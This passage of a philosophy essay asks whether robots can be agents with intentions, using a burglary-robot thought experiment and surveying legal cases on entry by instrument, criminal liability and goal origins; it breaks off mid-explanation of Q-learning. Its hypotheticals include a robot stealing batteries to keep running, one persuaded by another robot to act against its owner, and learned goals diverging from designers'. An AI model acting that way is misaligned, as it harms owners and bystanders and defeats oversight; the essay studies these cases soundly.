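In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that AI systems can be agents for reasons similar to those that apply to organisations. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and List thinks that if they can't explain the behaviour otherwise, there is provisional reason to believe that firms really are agents. An intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. List treats successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence that something meets these conditions, whereas Dennett thinks such prediction is enough to make something an intentional agent. List's view seems the better way to combine the two approaches, since it explains why the steered robot's sensible detour doesn't prove that the machine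 has beliefs.

List allows that some systems with limited capacities are best seen as advanced tools. His examples of limited systems include robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots. He also sets aside drones flown by remote pilots. That leaves the planning robot and the self-directed robot as agents. He argues that a sufficiently autonomous system is a separate agent from its designers and operators. He compares it to a grown child, whose parents helped shape the child but do not perform the child's actions.

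Agency may also come in degrees. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) profiles each system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A chatbot that only produces text has almost no efficacy, because a person must act on what it writes. The planning robot has a lot, because it moves the silver itself. It scores lower on autonomy, because it waits for an order much as a chatbot waits for a prompt. High autonomy also requires learning, so a robot that relied on its designer's rules at every obstacle would score lower than one that had learned from experience how to get past obstacles.

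The intentionality dimension concerns whether a system acts for reasons. As Dung reports, Patrick Butlin argues that some systems trained by reinforcement learning already do. In this training, a system learns which behaviour earns the most reward over time. A "model-based" system chooses actions by representing their likely results and how valuable those results would be. Butlin concludes that it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on them. A simpler system learns only that a certain action tends to earn reward in a certain situation.

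If the price of silver collapsed, a model-based robot could switch to jewellery as soon as it had the new price. A robot running on habit would keep going to the sideboard for silver until enough poorly rewarded trips had changed the habit. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals by reducing the value of an outcome and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

Dung thinks Butlin has described a demanding kind of goal-directedness, but that acting for reasons usually requires more. In his view, a system would qualify if it had flexible beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether anything less would be enough, and whether acting for reasons in fact depends on consciousness, though he does not build consciousness into the definition. Intending to take something doesn't seem to require reflection. A toddler who waits until nobody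 is looking and then takes a biscuit intends to take it, even if the toddler can't think about reasons. Butlin's condition has a different gap, because a model-based robot that recalculated at every step could have reasons for going to the sideboard without ever settling on a plan.

Other writers would use the word "agent" more sparingly. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, describes an agent as something that things can be "up to". It is up to the planning robot which room to search, but not whether to burgle the house. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within the limits of pre-programmed objectives and do not show true goal-directed behaviour. The planning robot's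 detour through the kitchen looks goal-directed in any ordinary sense, so their case against its agency has to rest on where the goal came from.

### Anderson's robot and his neighbour

In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) argues that a robot could meet the functional conditions and still have no genuine beliefs or desires. His example is Robby, a robot without consciousness whose owner, John, sends it to a distant planet to mine a chemical used in medicine. When the market for the medicine collapses, John moves Robby to another planet. By luck, the conditions there distort its sensors so that its detector for the medicinal chemical now finds a valuable solvent.

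Robby still reports that it has found the medicine, so John installs two translation devices. One changes "medicine" to "solvent" in Robby's speech, and the other changes "solvent" back to "medicine" in the input from its microphones. Everyone hears Robby say that it wants to mine the solvent, while its central system continues to produce sentences about the medicine. If the devices are parts of Robby, it wants the solvent. If they are external equipment, it wants the medicine and John is deceiving it. Anderson thinks nothing about the system's causal organisation settles which is right, and he calls this the composition problem.

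He then supposes that he does the same to his neighbour Sally. He takes her to a planet where her senses mislead her so consistently that she believes she is growing flowers at home, when she is mining the solvent for him. He also puts translation devices in her brain. It would be outrageous to say that she now wants to mine solvent. If she discovered the truth after fifty years, she would rightly say that he had wronged her. Anderson concludes that Sally's thoughts have definite content because her suffering matters morally, which he traces to her consciousness. Robby's states have only the meaning that John finds it useful to give them.

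Dennett's account of the improved thermostat gives part of an answer, because a richer connection to the world leaves less room for reinterpretation. In Anderson's story, Robby reports deposits half a metre down when they are fifty feet down, about thirty times deeper. A robot that kept track of its own digging would notice the error. But Anderson invites readers to give Robby whatever extra abilities they like, and he could adjust the distortions to match. Dennett says complexity makes a single interpretation inescapable in practice but never in principle.

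A better answer uses Anderson's own evidence about Sally. Part of our evidence that she wanted to grow flowers is how she would react to the truth, and we can apply the same test to Robby. Suppose John removed the devices, corrected the sensors and let Robby discover what it had been digging up. If Robby then abandoned the solvent and went looking for the medicine, the medicine had been its goal, and the devices were equipment for misleading it. If it carried on mining the solvent, its goal had changed. A functionalist can appeal to this difference because it depends on what Robby's internal states would cause it to do, not on whether Robby feels anything. Anderson could say that Robby's later behaviour is open to reinterpretation too. But then he would have to explain how Sally's consciousness makes her thoughts be about flowers rather than the solvent, and it is not obvious that a feeling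 alone could do that.

The same question would help with a robot built to fetch its owner's mislaid belongings. Suppose an operator alters it so that it registers the neighbour's silver as the owner's, and it brings the silver home. If it would return the silver on learning whose it was, it is like the removal man whose client lied to him.

Anderson also argues that functionalists would gain little by being right. Even if Robby had genuine intentions, he says, John would still treat it more like a thermostat than a person, because frustrating the aims of something that feels nothing carries little or no moral weight. He may be right about what people owe to robots. But a burgled householder wants to know who or what meant to take the silver, and the robot could be part of the answer even if nobody owes it anything.

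## How a robot could be an agent and a burglar's instrument at once

A third view holds that a robot can be both an agent and a burglar's instrument, which the two views set out so far assume is impossible. A man can steal a car from somebody else's garage by sending in a friend who believes the man owns the car. The friend has a purpose and a plan, so he is an agent, but he is also the thief's instrument. He can be both because "agent" describes what kind of thing he is and "instrument" describes his part in the thief's plan.

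"Instrument" here has a wider meaning than before and covers anything that a person uses to get something done. A crowbar is an instrument in this sense, and it is also a mere tool. The friend is an instrument too, but he is an agent rather than a mere tool, because the other man's purposes only partly explain why he went in. His own false belief about the car also helps to explain it. The planning robot could likewise be both an instrument and an agent.

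### Partners or working animals

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) grades agency by what a system can do. At the lowest grade, a system uses representations to pursue a goal within a limited domain. Nyholm's example, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. A more advanced agent also follows rules about how it may pursue its goal. If somebody supervises it and can stop it or take over, Nyholm calls its agency supervised and deferential. A responsible agent can also understand criticism and either defend what it did or change its behavior.

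Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots have supervised agency. A car finds its own way to the grocery store, but its passenger chose the store, and the passenger or the engineers can intervene. He argues that the car therefore acts in collaboration with people and not on its own. A child who plays with toys while its parents watch is acting alone. But a child who rakes leaves because a parent told it to, and whose work the parent checks, is acting together with the parent, even if the child does all the raking. He also gives the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible.

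The planning robot fits this pattern as long as its operator can call it back. He chose the goal and the robot carries it out, so on Nyholm's account they burgle the house together and only the operator is to blame.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that such systems have supervised agency but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Collaborators share an intention, like two people out for a walk together and unlike two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. Philosophers disagree about what this involves. Margaret Gilbert thinks the partners take on obligations to each other, and Köhler argues that only agents capable of responsibility could have those. Searle thinks each partner has a special "we-intention", which he regards as a basic biological phenomenon, so a machine could not have one.

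Bratman's account is the easiest for a machine to satisfy. Each partner must intend that they do the task together. Each must also intend that they do it because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and both must know this about each other. Köhler argues that a self-driving car can do its job without meeting even the first condition. The passenger intends to use the car to get home and the car intends to drive to a certain address, but neither has to intend that they drive there together. Giving one partner authority over the other doesn't remove the need for a shared intention, because the version of Bratman's account that covers bosses and subordinates still requires one.

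Köhler compares these systems to working animals. People use horses for travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to control pests, and the animals are still agents while they are being used. A person who sells an attack dog must have trained it properly and must warn the buyer of the risks, and the handler must not set it on innocent people. Köhler thinks the designers and users of robots have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control. They can't escape responsibility by saying that the robot was unpredictable, since sending out an armed robot that nobody can predict is reckless. If the risk was low and everybody took proper care, the harm was an accident.

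Köhler also argues that whether the instrument is an agent makes no difference to the user's responsibility. If using something carries a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander, it does not matter morally whether that thing is a dog or a machine that isn't an agent. If he is right, calling robots agents need not have the effect Bryson feared, which was to let the people behind them escape responsibility.

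Köhler is right that supervising something differs from collaborating with it, but he contrasts the two too sharply. Suppose the removal man's lying client picks up the other end of the wardrobe. They carry it downstairs together, with a shared intention to get it into the van, and the client is still using him to steal it. A robot that represented itself and its operator as a team could be in the same position, acting as a partner in carrying the goods but not in the theft.

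### Burglary through people, dogs and poles

English courts already treat a person as both an agent and an instrument. In the 1994 case *Wheelhouse*, a man persuaded an innocent dupe to go into the garage of a house and fetch a car that the man meant to steal. The man was convicted of burglary even though the dupe was acquitted. In law, the man had entered the garage through the dupe, without going in himself.

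Textbook writers extend the reasoning to a trained dog. If a man waits outside while his dog goes in and takes something for him, he commits burglary through the dog. The dupe is innocent because he has a false belief about who owns the car, whereas the dog is innocent because it has no idea of stealing, like a planning robot that can't represent ownership.

A burglar can use a pole to reach into a house, even though the pole itself can't be innocent or guilty. In the Singapore High Court's *Nur Jihad bin Rosli v Public Prosecutor* (2018), the appellant had stood in the corridor outside a flat and used a bamboo pole to hook a bag through an open window. He did not dispute the theft, but he challenged his conviction for house-breaking because that offence required him to have entered the flat, and no part of his body had gone inside.

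His lawyers argued that "entering" ordinarily means that a person goes in. Under the statute's explanatory note, introducing any part of the trespasser's body was sufficient, and the note did not mention objects. The lawyers also argued that the lesser offence of theft in a dwelling already covered what he had done, that ordinary people could not be expected to look up old English cases, and that he should have the benefit of any doubt. The prosecution replied that "sufficient" does not mean "necessary", and that "whoever" in the statute identifies who is liable and does not restrict what has to go through the window. For example, a person can intrude on a woman's privacy by setting up a camera without being in the room.

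Justice See Kee Oon agreed with the prosecution and held that using an instrument to enter is enough, even if no part of the body goes in. He took the offence's purpose to be protecting homes and certain other buildings against any degree of intrusion. On the defence's reading, a thief who put one finger through the window would have entered the flat, but one who reached much further in with a pole would not. Two English cases, from 1785 and 1850, also supported him, since they treated putting in a hook to take goods out as an entry.

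He did not decide what happens when the instrument, like a robot, is not literally an extension of the offender's body. The Singapore legislature has since renamed the offence, but according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Penal Code 1871 s 442*, it still depends on "entering", and the section retains the note about body parts.

The judge quoted an English textbook, *Smith's Law of Theft*, on the question he left open. The textbook says that a man who sends a child under ten into a building to steal has entered it through an innocent agent, and that it is hard to see why sending in a monkey should be different. If a monkey counts, it says, then a hook or a "remote controlled robotic device" must count too, unless the courts distinguish animate instruments from inanimate ones. But it also explains why judges might abandon the old rules about instruments, which seem to imply that someone who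 posts a time bomb from abroad has "entered" the building where it arrives. One solution it mentions is to require the burglar to be at the scene.

The law on entry by instrument is still unsettled in England and Wales. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Theft Act Offences*, says that putting any part of the body inside can be enough, but does not discuss instruments. The modern cases on how much entry burglary requires are also about bodies. *Answers to self-test questions* (Monaghan, 2022) explains that a 1973 decision required an entry to be "effective and substantial", and that the Court of Appeal dropped "substantial" in 1985.

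The argument for counting a robot's entry as its operator's seems stronger. If burglars had to be at the scene, a man steering a robot from a car parked outside would be a burglar, but a man steering the same robot from his sofa would not, even though the householder suffered the same intrusion. A prosecutor could also compare the robot to either the bamboo pole or the dupe in the garage. The operator would be guilty either way, so the court would not have to decide whether the robot was an agent.

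An operator can also commit an offence before the robot reaches a house. Under section 25 of the *Theft Act 1968*, known as going equipped, a person away from home must not have with him any article for use in a burglary or theft. A robot is a manufactured object, and the section does not exclude articles that can move or plan, so a robot very probably qualifies. If the robot was built for burglary, that is evidence that the defendant had it for that purpose.

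The words "has with him" are harder to satisfy. They also appear in the offence of aggravated burglary, which involves weapons. For that offence, the Crown Prosecution Service advises that a defendant need not be carrying the item, but that its closeness and accessibility matter. An operator with the robot in the boot of his car is therefore going equipped, but one who sends it out from his kitchen is not, because he is at home and no longer has the robot with him once it is in the street.

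A robot that can plan could be an article under section 25, although nobody would call a human accomplice one. An hour later, the same robot could be the innocent agent through which its operator commits burglary.

### The four robots in court

If the English courts accept that a person can enter a building by means of a robot, and whoever sends the robot out intends to steal, the rules give these results.

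| Version | Who enters, in law | Who intends to steal | Who is guilty of burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Scripted | Whoever set it going | Whoever set it going | Whoever set it going |
| Planning | The operator, through the robot | The operator, and perhaps the robot | The operator |
| Self-directed | Nobody, though the robot is inside | At most the robot | Nobody |

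With the scripted robot, the intent to steal and the entry can happen at different times. A thief who reaches in with a pole intends to steal as he does it. But a man could start the robot at midnight, regret it at one o'clock and be unable to call it back before it enters the house at three. Nobody would intend to steal at the moment of entry. Prosecutors would probably charge him with attempted burglary, because he intended to steal when he sent the robot off.

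The planning robot is a harder case for the law if its operator is honest. Suppose he asks it for a silver teapot, expecting it to buy one, and it takes one from the neighbour's house because it calculates that this is the cheapest option. He did not intend to steal, so he isn't a guilty person acting through an innocent agent. He can't be an accessory either, because an accessory needs somebody else to have committed the crime, and a robot is not a person in law. Carelessness isn't enough, since burglary requires intention. Hal Ashton, a computer scientist who has studied how criminal lawyers define intention, worries that firms could exploit this gap by giving programs the kind of work in which an employee's intentions would make the firm liable.

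A self-directed robot leaves a gap in responsibility from the start. If it breaks into a shop for batteries because it wants to keep running, the shopkeeper has lost his stock much as he might lose a chicken to a fox, with no one to blame. Nyholm accepts that robots outside human control could leave a real gap of this kind. His example is a military robot that appears on a battlefield out of nowhere, but most robots will have an owner, whose responsibility depends on what he does.

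Watching a burglary is not enough to make the robot's owner a burglar. *S v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2003), a case report from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, concerns a defendant who stood outside a building while two companions went in and came out with various items. He had not known what they intended, and merely standing there did not make him guilty of burglary. An owner who looks on in surprise as his robot comes out of the house next door is in a similar position.

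But if he keeps the silver, he can be guilty of theft. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that a person who got property without stealing it can appropriate it later by keeping it as an owner would. If he does so dishonestly and intends the neighbour never to get it back, he steals it. Prosecutors would find it harder to charge him with handling stolen goods. In *Walters v Lunt*, a 1951 case, parents had received a tricycle that their seven-year-old son had taken. The child was too young to commit theft, so the tricycle was not stolen property. Silver taken by a robot that nobody sent would not be stolen property either, for much the same reason.

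So the owner of a self-directed robot isn't free to profit from its theft, and he may also have to compensate the neighbour if he was negligent. But nobody can be convicted of entering a home in order to steal. It is not clear that this gap in the law of burglary is a defect, since nobody thinks the law is defective for not applying to animals such as foxes.

### Intent defined for a program

Even if nobody can convict the robot, it may be useful to know whether it entered the house in order to steal. Ashton argues that some conduct is criminal only because of the intention behind it. For example, a trader may place an order and later cancel it, but may not place it intending to cancel. Ashton therefore argues that we need a definition of intent that applies to programs to tell whether a program acting by itself has done something forbidden. He takes his definitions from criminal law and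 does not claim that programs deserve blame.

| Kind of intent | When a program has it | An example from the planning robot's burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result | Lifting the teapot in order to carry it off |
| Means-end | It causes an earlier result that is necessary for something it directly intends | Getting into the dining room |
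| Oblique | A side effect is almost certain, by the program's own estimate, to follow from its action or from its success, and the program is not trying to prevent it | Leaving the family without a teapot, if the robot can represent that |
| Ulterior | It foresees a later situation in which it would intend a result, and is already committed to acting if that situation arises | Crossing the threshold, committed to taking any silver it finds |

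The word "aims" in the first definition might seem circular, so Ashton offers a test. A program aims at a result if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to produce that result. The planning robot was aiming at silver if it would not have gone to the sideboard had there been no way to get silver from it. The result does not have to be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot intends to kill, and a robot that enters a house with little chance of finding silver can still intend to take some.

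Burglary requires ulterior intent, which for the robot links the moment it enters to the moment it finds the silver. When it finds the silver, it will directly intend to take it. If it is already committed to taking it when it comes through the door, it enters with intent to take silver. The scripted robot has no such intent, because it has no alternative actions to choose from and would make the same movements in an empty room.

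A robot that can't represent ownership can take the teapot without intending to steal it, because it can't observe or infer an owner's loss and so doesn't intend one. If a robot does represent the teapot as the neighbour's and expects that he will never get it back, it at least obliquely intends his loss. That is much closer to an intention to steal, though theft also requires dishonesty.

Ashton has a looser standard for commitment than Bratman does. He suggests that a program whose policy is fixed when it goes into use is arguably already committed to whatever that policy will make it do. On this reading, even the robot that keeps recalculating its best movement enters the house with ulterior intent.

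The same reading seems to count too many things as intentions. Suppose a household robot would steal batteries if its charge fell to two per cent, and can foresee that this might happen. It would then intend theft from the day its owner switched it on, even if its charge never fell below fifty. Ashton recognises this problem and suggests that, under the English law of attempts, such a program would already be committing a crime when somebody put it into use. He compares this to the "pre-crime" of science fiction. A person who would steal bread if he were starving does not intend to steal it while he is well fed. Ulterior intent should require that the robot is doing something now in order to take the silver later, as the planning robot is when it goes through the door.

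### Prosecuting the robot itself

Some lawyers would go further and hold robots criminally liable. Gabriel Hallevy set out three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In the first, a person commits the crime through the robot, as in *Wheelhouse*. In the second, the programmer or user did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of his actions. Hallevy's example is a man who programs a robot to rob a bank, during which it kills somebody who resists. The third is direct liability, in which the robot itself is guilty because it performed the act and had the required mental state.

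Hallevy thinks the models can apply together, so a court could convict both the planning robot and its operator. In England, the second model would not make the honest man who wanted a teapot a burglar, because foreseeability does not satisfy the requirement of an intention to steal. The third model depends on a loose definition of mental states. For Hallevy, a robot has knowledge if it takes in and processes information about the facts, and it has a specific intention if it has a purpose and acts to achieve it. He also suggests equivalents for human punishments, such as deleting the software in place of a death sentence.

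By that standard, the planning robot has at least the intention to take the silver. But an intention and a forbidden act are not enough for guilt. A nine-year-old who takes a games console from the house next door has both, and an English court still can't convict him. Applying Hallevy's third model would require showing that a robot is more like an adult than a child, and having a purpose does not show that.

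In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu sets three conditions that a robot must meet before it can be criminally liable. It must have algorithms capable of making non-trivial, morally relevant decisions, be able to communicate those decisions to people, and be allowed by its makers or owners to act without immediate human supervision. The planning robot meets the last condition. It would probably fail the first if it only ranked the contents of a house by price. A robot that weighed the owner's loss against its instructions, decided to steal anyway and could report its decision would come much closer to meeting all three.

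Hu's reasons for convicting such a robot concern people more than the robot. A conviction would publicly condemn the wrong, might give victims some satisfaction, and would encourage the people responsible for the robot to prevent another offence.

In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend reject robot liability for now. They argue that blame makes sense only for someone who can look back on an act as their own and judge it by moral standards. A robot can't do this and wouldn't understand its punishment as punishment, so they concentrate on the people who make and use robots. Baker's point about the first-person perspective supports their argument, since a robot that can't recognise the burglary as its own act can't regret it.

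This is a strong objection to Hallevy, who offers to find guilt in the robot itself, but a weaker one to Hu, since a conviction could reassure a victim even if the robot understood none of it. Hu can also point out that English courts convict and fine companies, although a company has no conscience and can't go to prison. Traditionally, judges treated the intentions of a few senior people as the company's own. Prosecutors don't need to prove that those people intended anything for the offence of failing to prevent fraud, in force since September 2025. A large organisation can be guilty if someone acting for it committed a fraud meant to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this.

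Parliament and the courts made companies liable without first establishing that they have minds. List argues that companies are agents, but a judge who disagreed with him would impose the same fine. A dog plainly wants things and pursues them, but no modern English court would try it for theft. So we can't infer whether robots have intentions from whether the law makes them liable.

Companies also differ from robots in a way that weakens Hu's case. A company can pay a fine from its own money, and its shareholders can replace the managers responsible. A robot owns nothing, so its owner would have to pay any fine, and would lose a machine if a court ordered the robot's deletion. It would be simpler to make the owner liable for failing to prevent the theft.

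Recent legal developments have mostly concerned the people behind AI systems. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper that raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality but did not recommend it. Since January 2026, a Californian statute known as AB 316 has barred the excuse that worried Bryson. A defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute leaves open whether a system can act autonomously. If a Californian's robot stole from a neighbour, the owner could truthfully say that the robot chose the house, but this would not be a defence if the neighbour sued him.

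## Whether a goal given by a programmer can be the robot's own

Even if a robot chose which house to burgle, someone who thinks it is only a tool can reply that a person made the more basic choice of its goal. Simon (2020) similarly argues in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* that robots lack intentionality and free will because any morally charged decision they make results from their programming. Bryson and Rehak also deny that robots are agents, partly because people give robots their goals.

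One argument is that a burglary robot tries to take valuables only because its designer gave it that aim, so the aim is the designer's and not the robot's. This conclusion needs the further premise that an aim which comes from outside is not one's own.

A person's goal can be their own even if someone else gave it to them. In *Oliver Twist*, Fagin trains boys to pick pockets. The Artful Dodger might never have stolen a handkerchief without Fagin, but when he takes one, he intends to take it, even though Fagin wants it too.

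A defender of the argument could say that the Dodger already wanted food, company and Fagin's approval, and took up stealing because it helped him get them. The robot had no aims until its designer gave it some. So perhaps the premise should be that a thing has no aims of its own if all its aims derive from ones that came from outside. This version is harder to dismiss, but it may imply that humans have no aims of their own either.

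### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401. The sleeper's capsule will need energy and protection for over 400 years, and distant descendants may not care enough to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road through the site. So the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can search for energy and get out of danger.

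Because its owner is unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete with other robots for energy, or work out when to cooperate with them. It derives new goals from its ultimate goal of keeping the owner alive, and it may pursue some of them for a century. Another robot might persuade it to put a different mission first, so that it acts against its owner's interests.

Philosophers who think artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot never really decides or plans anything. Dennett replies that human beings are in the same position, borrowing the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection gave people hunger, fear and affection for their children because ancestors with those feelings left more copies of their genes. If the robot's goals belong only to its owner, then by the same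 reasoning ours belong only to our genes. But a couple who decide not to have children are plainly acting on a goal of their own that does nothing for their genes.

Dennett concludes that a goal can be both derived and real, in robots as in people. He first compared the two in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality". In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) complained that philosophers had dismissed or ignored the comparison, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He was right about the biology, but it concerns how bodies came to be built as they are. His critics dispute that it also explains what people's thoughts are about.

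One reply to Dennett is that a robot can get its aims from its designer's intentions, but humans can't get theirs from evolution, which has no intentions. The sleeper wanted to survive and the engineers planned how the robot would behave, whereas genes can't want or plan anything, so human aims can only belong to humans themselves. Dennett anticipates this objection and answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason that nobody has in mind. For example, hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. Anyone who says what hearts are for is already treating evolution somewhat like a designer.

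This answer makes evolution look more like a designer, but a difference remains, since evolution favours good pumps without wanting them. Even if only a designer has intentions, though, that shows only that somebody besides the robot has the aim. Suppose that a faulty update happens to leave a household robot with exactly the same program as a burglar's planning robot. Nobody intended the household robot to take silver, but it would go after silver in exactly the same way. If a designer's intention is all that stops the burglar's robot from having an aim of its own, then the household robot has one, even though the two are identical inside. Searle would say that neither has an intention, but his reasons concern what a program can do, not who wrote it.

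### People with implanted values

The origin of a robot's goals may matter more to whether it is responsible for its actions. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose for the sake of argument that engineers build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible for what it did, because engineers gave it its character.

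They rely on a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she thinks about it. Although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because they acquired their values in different ways.

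Mele calls a value compelled if the agent can't get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. He applies this even to an imaginary agent whom a devil creates with fixed values. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like that agent. A robot can learn, but it needs an objective to motivate its learning, and it can't shed the one its engineers gave it.

One might object that genes and upbringing program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that outside causes don't undermine autonomy as such, but a certain kind of process does. They imagine the son of a tyrannical soldier who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later rejects almost all of those values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same.

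However, Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of the compulsion needn't be an agent. That weakens their reply, because nobody chooses to dislike pain and hardly anyone could stop disliking it. If a natural process can compel an attitude, some basic human attitudes seem compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people can reject many of their other values. But then the robot's problem is that it can't revise its goals, not that an engineer supplied them. A robot that could rewrite its goals would be a different case.

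Even if Hakli and Mäkelä's argument succeeds, the robot could still have intentions. They themselves expect most roboticists and many philosophers to grant robots beliefs, desires and intentions, at least of a simple kind. Stories about manipulated people also separate intention from responsibility. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, describes one of Mele's, in which Sally is among the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values overnight with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her values, so she devises a plan and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Sally isn't responsible, but she still killed George intentionally.

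Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill a person called White. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic just before he considers what to do. In the second, they have programmed him in advance. In the third, he gets the same tendencies from growing up in an egoistic society. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in any of them. The argument depends on Plum making a real decision each time, since no argument would be needed to excuse him if the neuroscientists had just moved his arm.

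Philosophers also dispute the claim about responsibility. Harry Frankfurt held that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice doesn't affect how freely a person acts. Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument by starting with the ordinary Plum. He argues that an open-minded person should suspend judgement about whether he is responsible, and concludes that we should do the same for the Plum with the button.

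Intention is more open to doubt when the manipulators intervene during the act. In the first case, Plum's decision depends on what the neuroscientists choose to do at that moment. One could argue that this causes the action in a deviant way, as when a frightening thought loosened the climber's grip on the rope. Plum would then be more like the steered robot.

But that doubt does not apply to Mele's character Ernie. A goddess who knows the laws of nature and the whole state of the universe creates him as a fertilised egg so that he will perform a particular action thirty years later. She finishes her work before he is born. Ernie has a designer with real intentions for him, unlike people shaped only by evolution, but nothing in the story suggests that he acts without meaning to.

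When people say that Sally's desire to kill George is not her own, they mean that it doesn't come from her character and that she had no chance to reject it. It is still hers in that it is a state of her mind and guides what she does. Blame may require the first kind of ownership, but an intention, as defined here, requires only the second. A robot with a built-in, unalterable desire for silver could therefore intend to take the silver, even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right that it isn't to blame.

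### When the designer's goal never reaches the machine

A designer who wants silver may fail to give the robot that aim. In his blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. It doesn't seem to have the goal of ridding the world of blue things, though anyone watching would say it did. If a grey projector casts a blue hologram in front of it, the robot fires at the hologram every time and ignores the projector. If somebody puts a colour-reversing lens over its camera, it doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

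Alexander adds that giving this robot human-level intelligence in a separate module would not change its behavior. The module would know that the robot was now shooting at yellow things, but the program that fires the laser would not use its output. He concludes that only the makers ever had the goal of getting rid of blue, and that they lost it when they turned it into code. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning it carries out a routine and doesn't choose actions for their results.

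This is a good objection to seeing a goal in every useful machine, such as the scripted robot. But it also undermines the argument that the robot's aim belongs to its designer, since the scripted robot has no aim.

A programmer can also write the goal itself into the machine, which then predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action with the best result. In the comments on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagines a robot of this kind that behaves just like the original. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. Dai asks what this robot actually wants, given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. The planning robot could have a similar problem if its program defined valuables by a list of shapes and prices, because it would be pursuing something slightly different from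 what its designer meant by "valuables".

Training leaves more room for a mismatch between the robot's goal and the designer's, because nobody writes down the resulting behaviour. The designer chooses examples or a reward, and an automatic process adjusts the robot until it does well. The robot can learn a goal that differs from what the designer wanted, and even from what the designer rewarded.

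An instruction such as "bring back valuables" works differently, because the robot receiving it can already plan and tends to do what people ask. Earlier programming or training gave it that tendency, and the operator only supplies the goal for this job, as the lying client did for the removal man.

### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning distinguishes a machine that acts from one that only does what its designer arranged. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions. An internal state of the system must be correlated with a feature of its surroundings, the system must learn to behave in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

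For example, suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets. In the blue-shooting robot, a camera reading also correlates with the presence of blue things, but the programmers connected that reading to the laser because of what they knew about blue things, not because of anything the robot had learned.

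Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connection that learning does. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. This behaviour certainly has a purpose, but it is less clear how far the purpose is the chick's own. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this is not a full defence of the requirement.

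Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each attempt in training, it received the correct label and adjusted itself to make that label more likely. Internal patterns that occur with pictures of pandas came to cause the answer "panda", so AlexNet meets the conditions. But it isn't trying to achieve anything, and its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

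In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system's actions affect the situation it faces next, and it receives a reward instead of the correct answer. Butlin's example is a system that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do, with the score as its reward. A move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a position where the system can score, so it has to learn the value of such moves.

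It does this by keeping an estimate, written Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate by an amount that depends on

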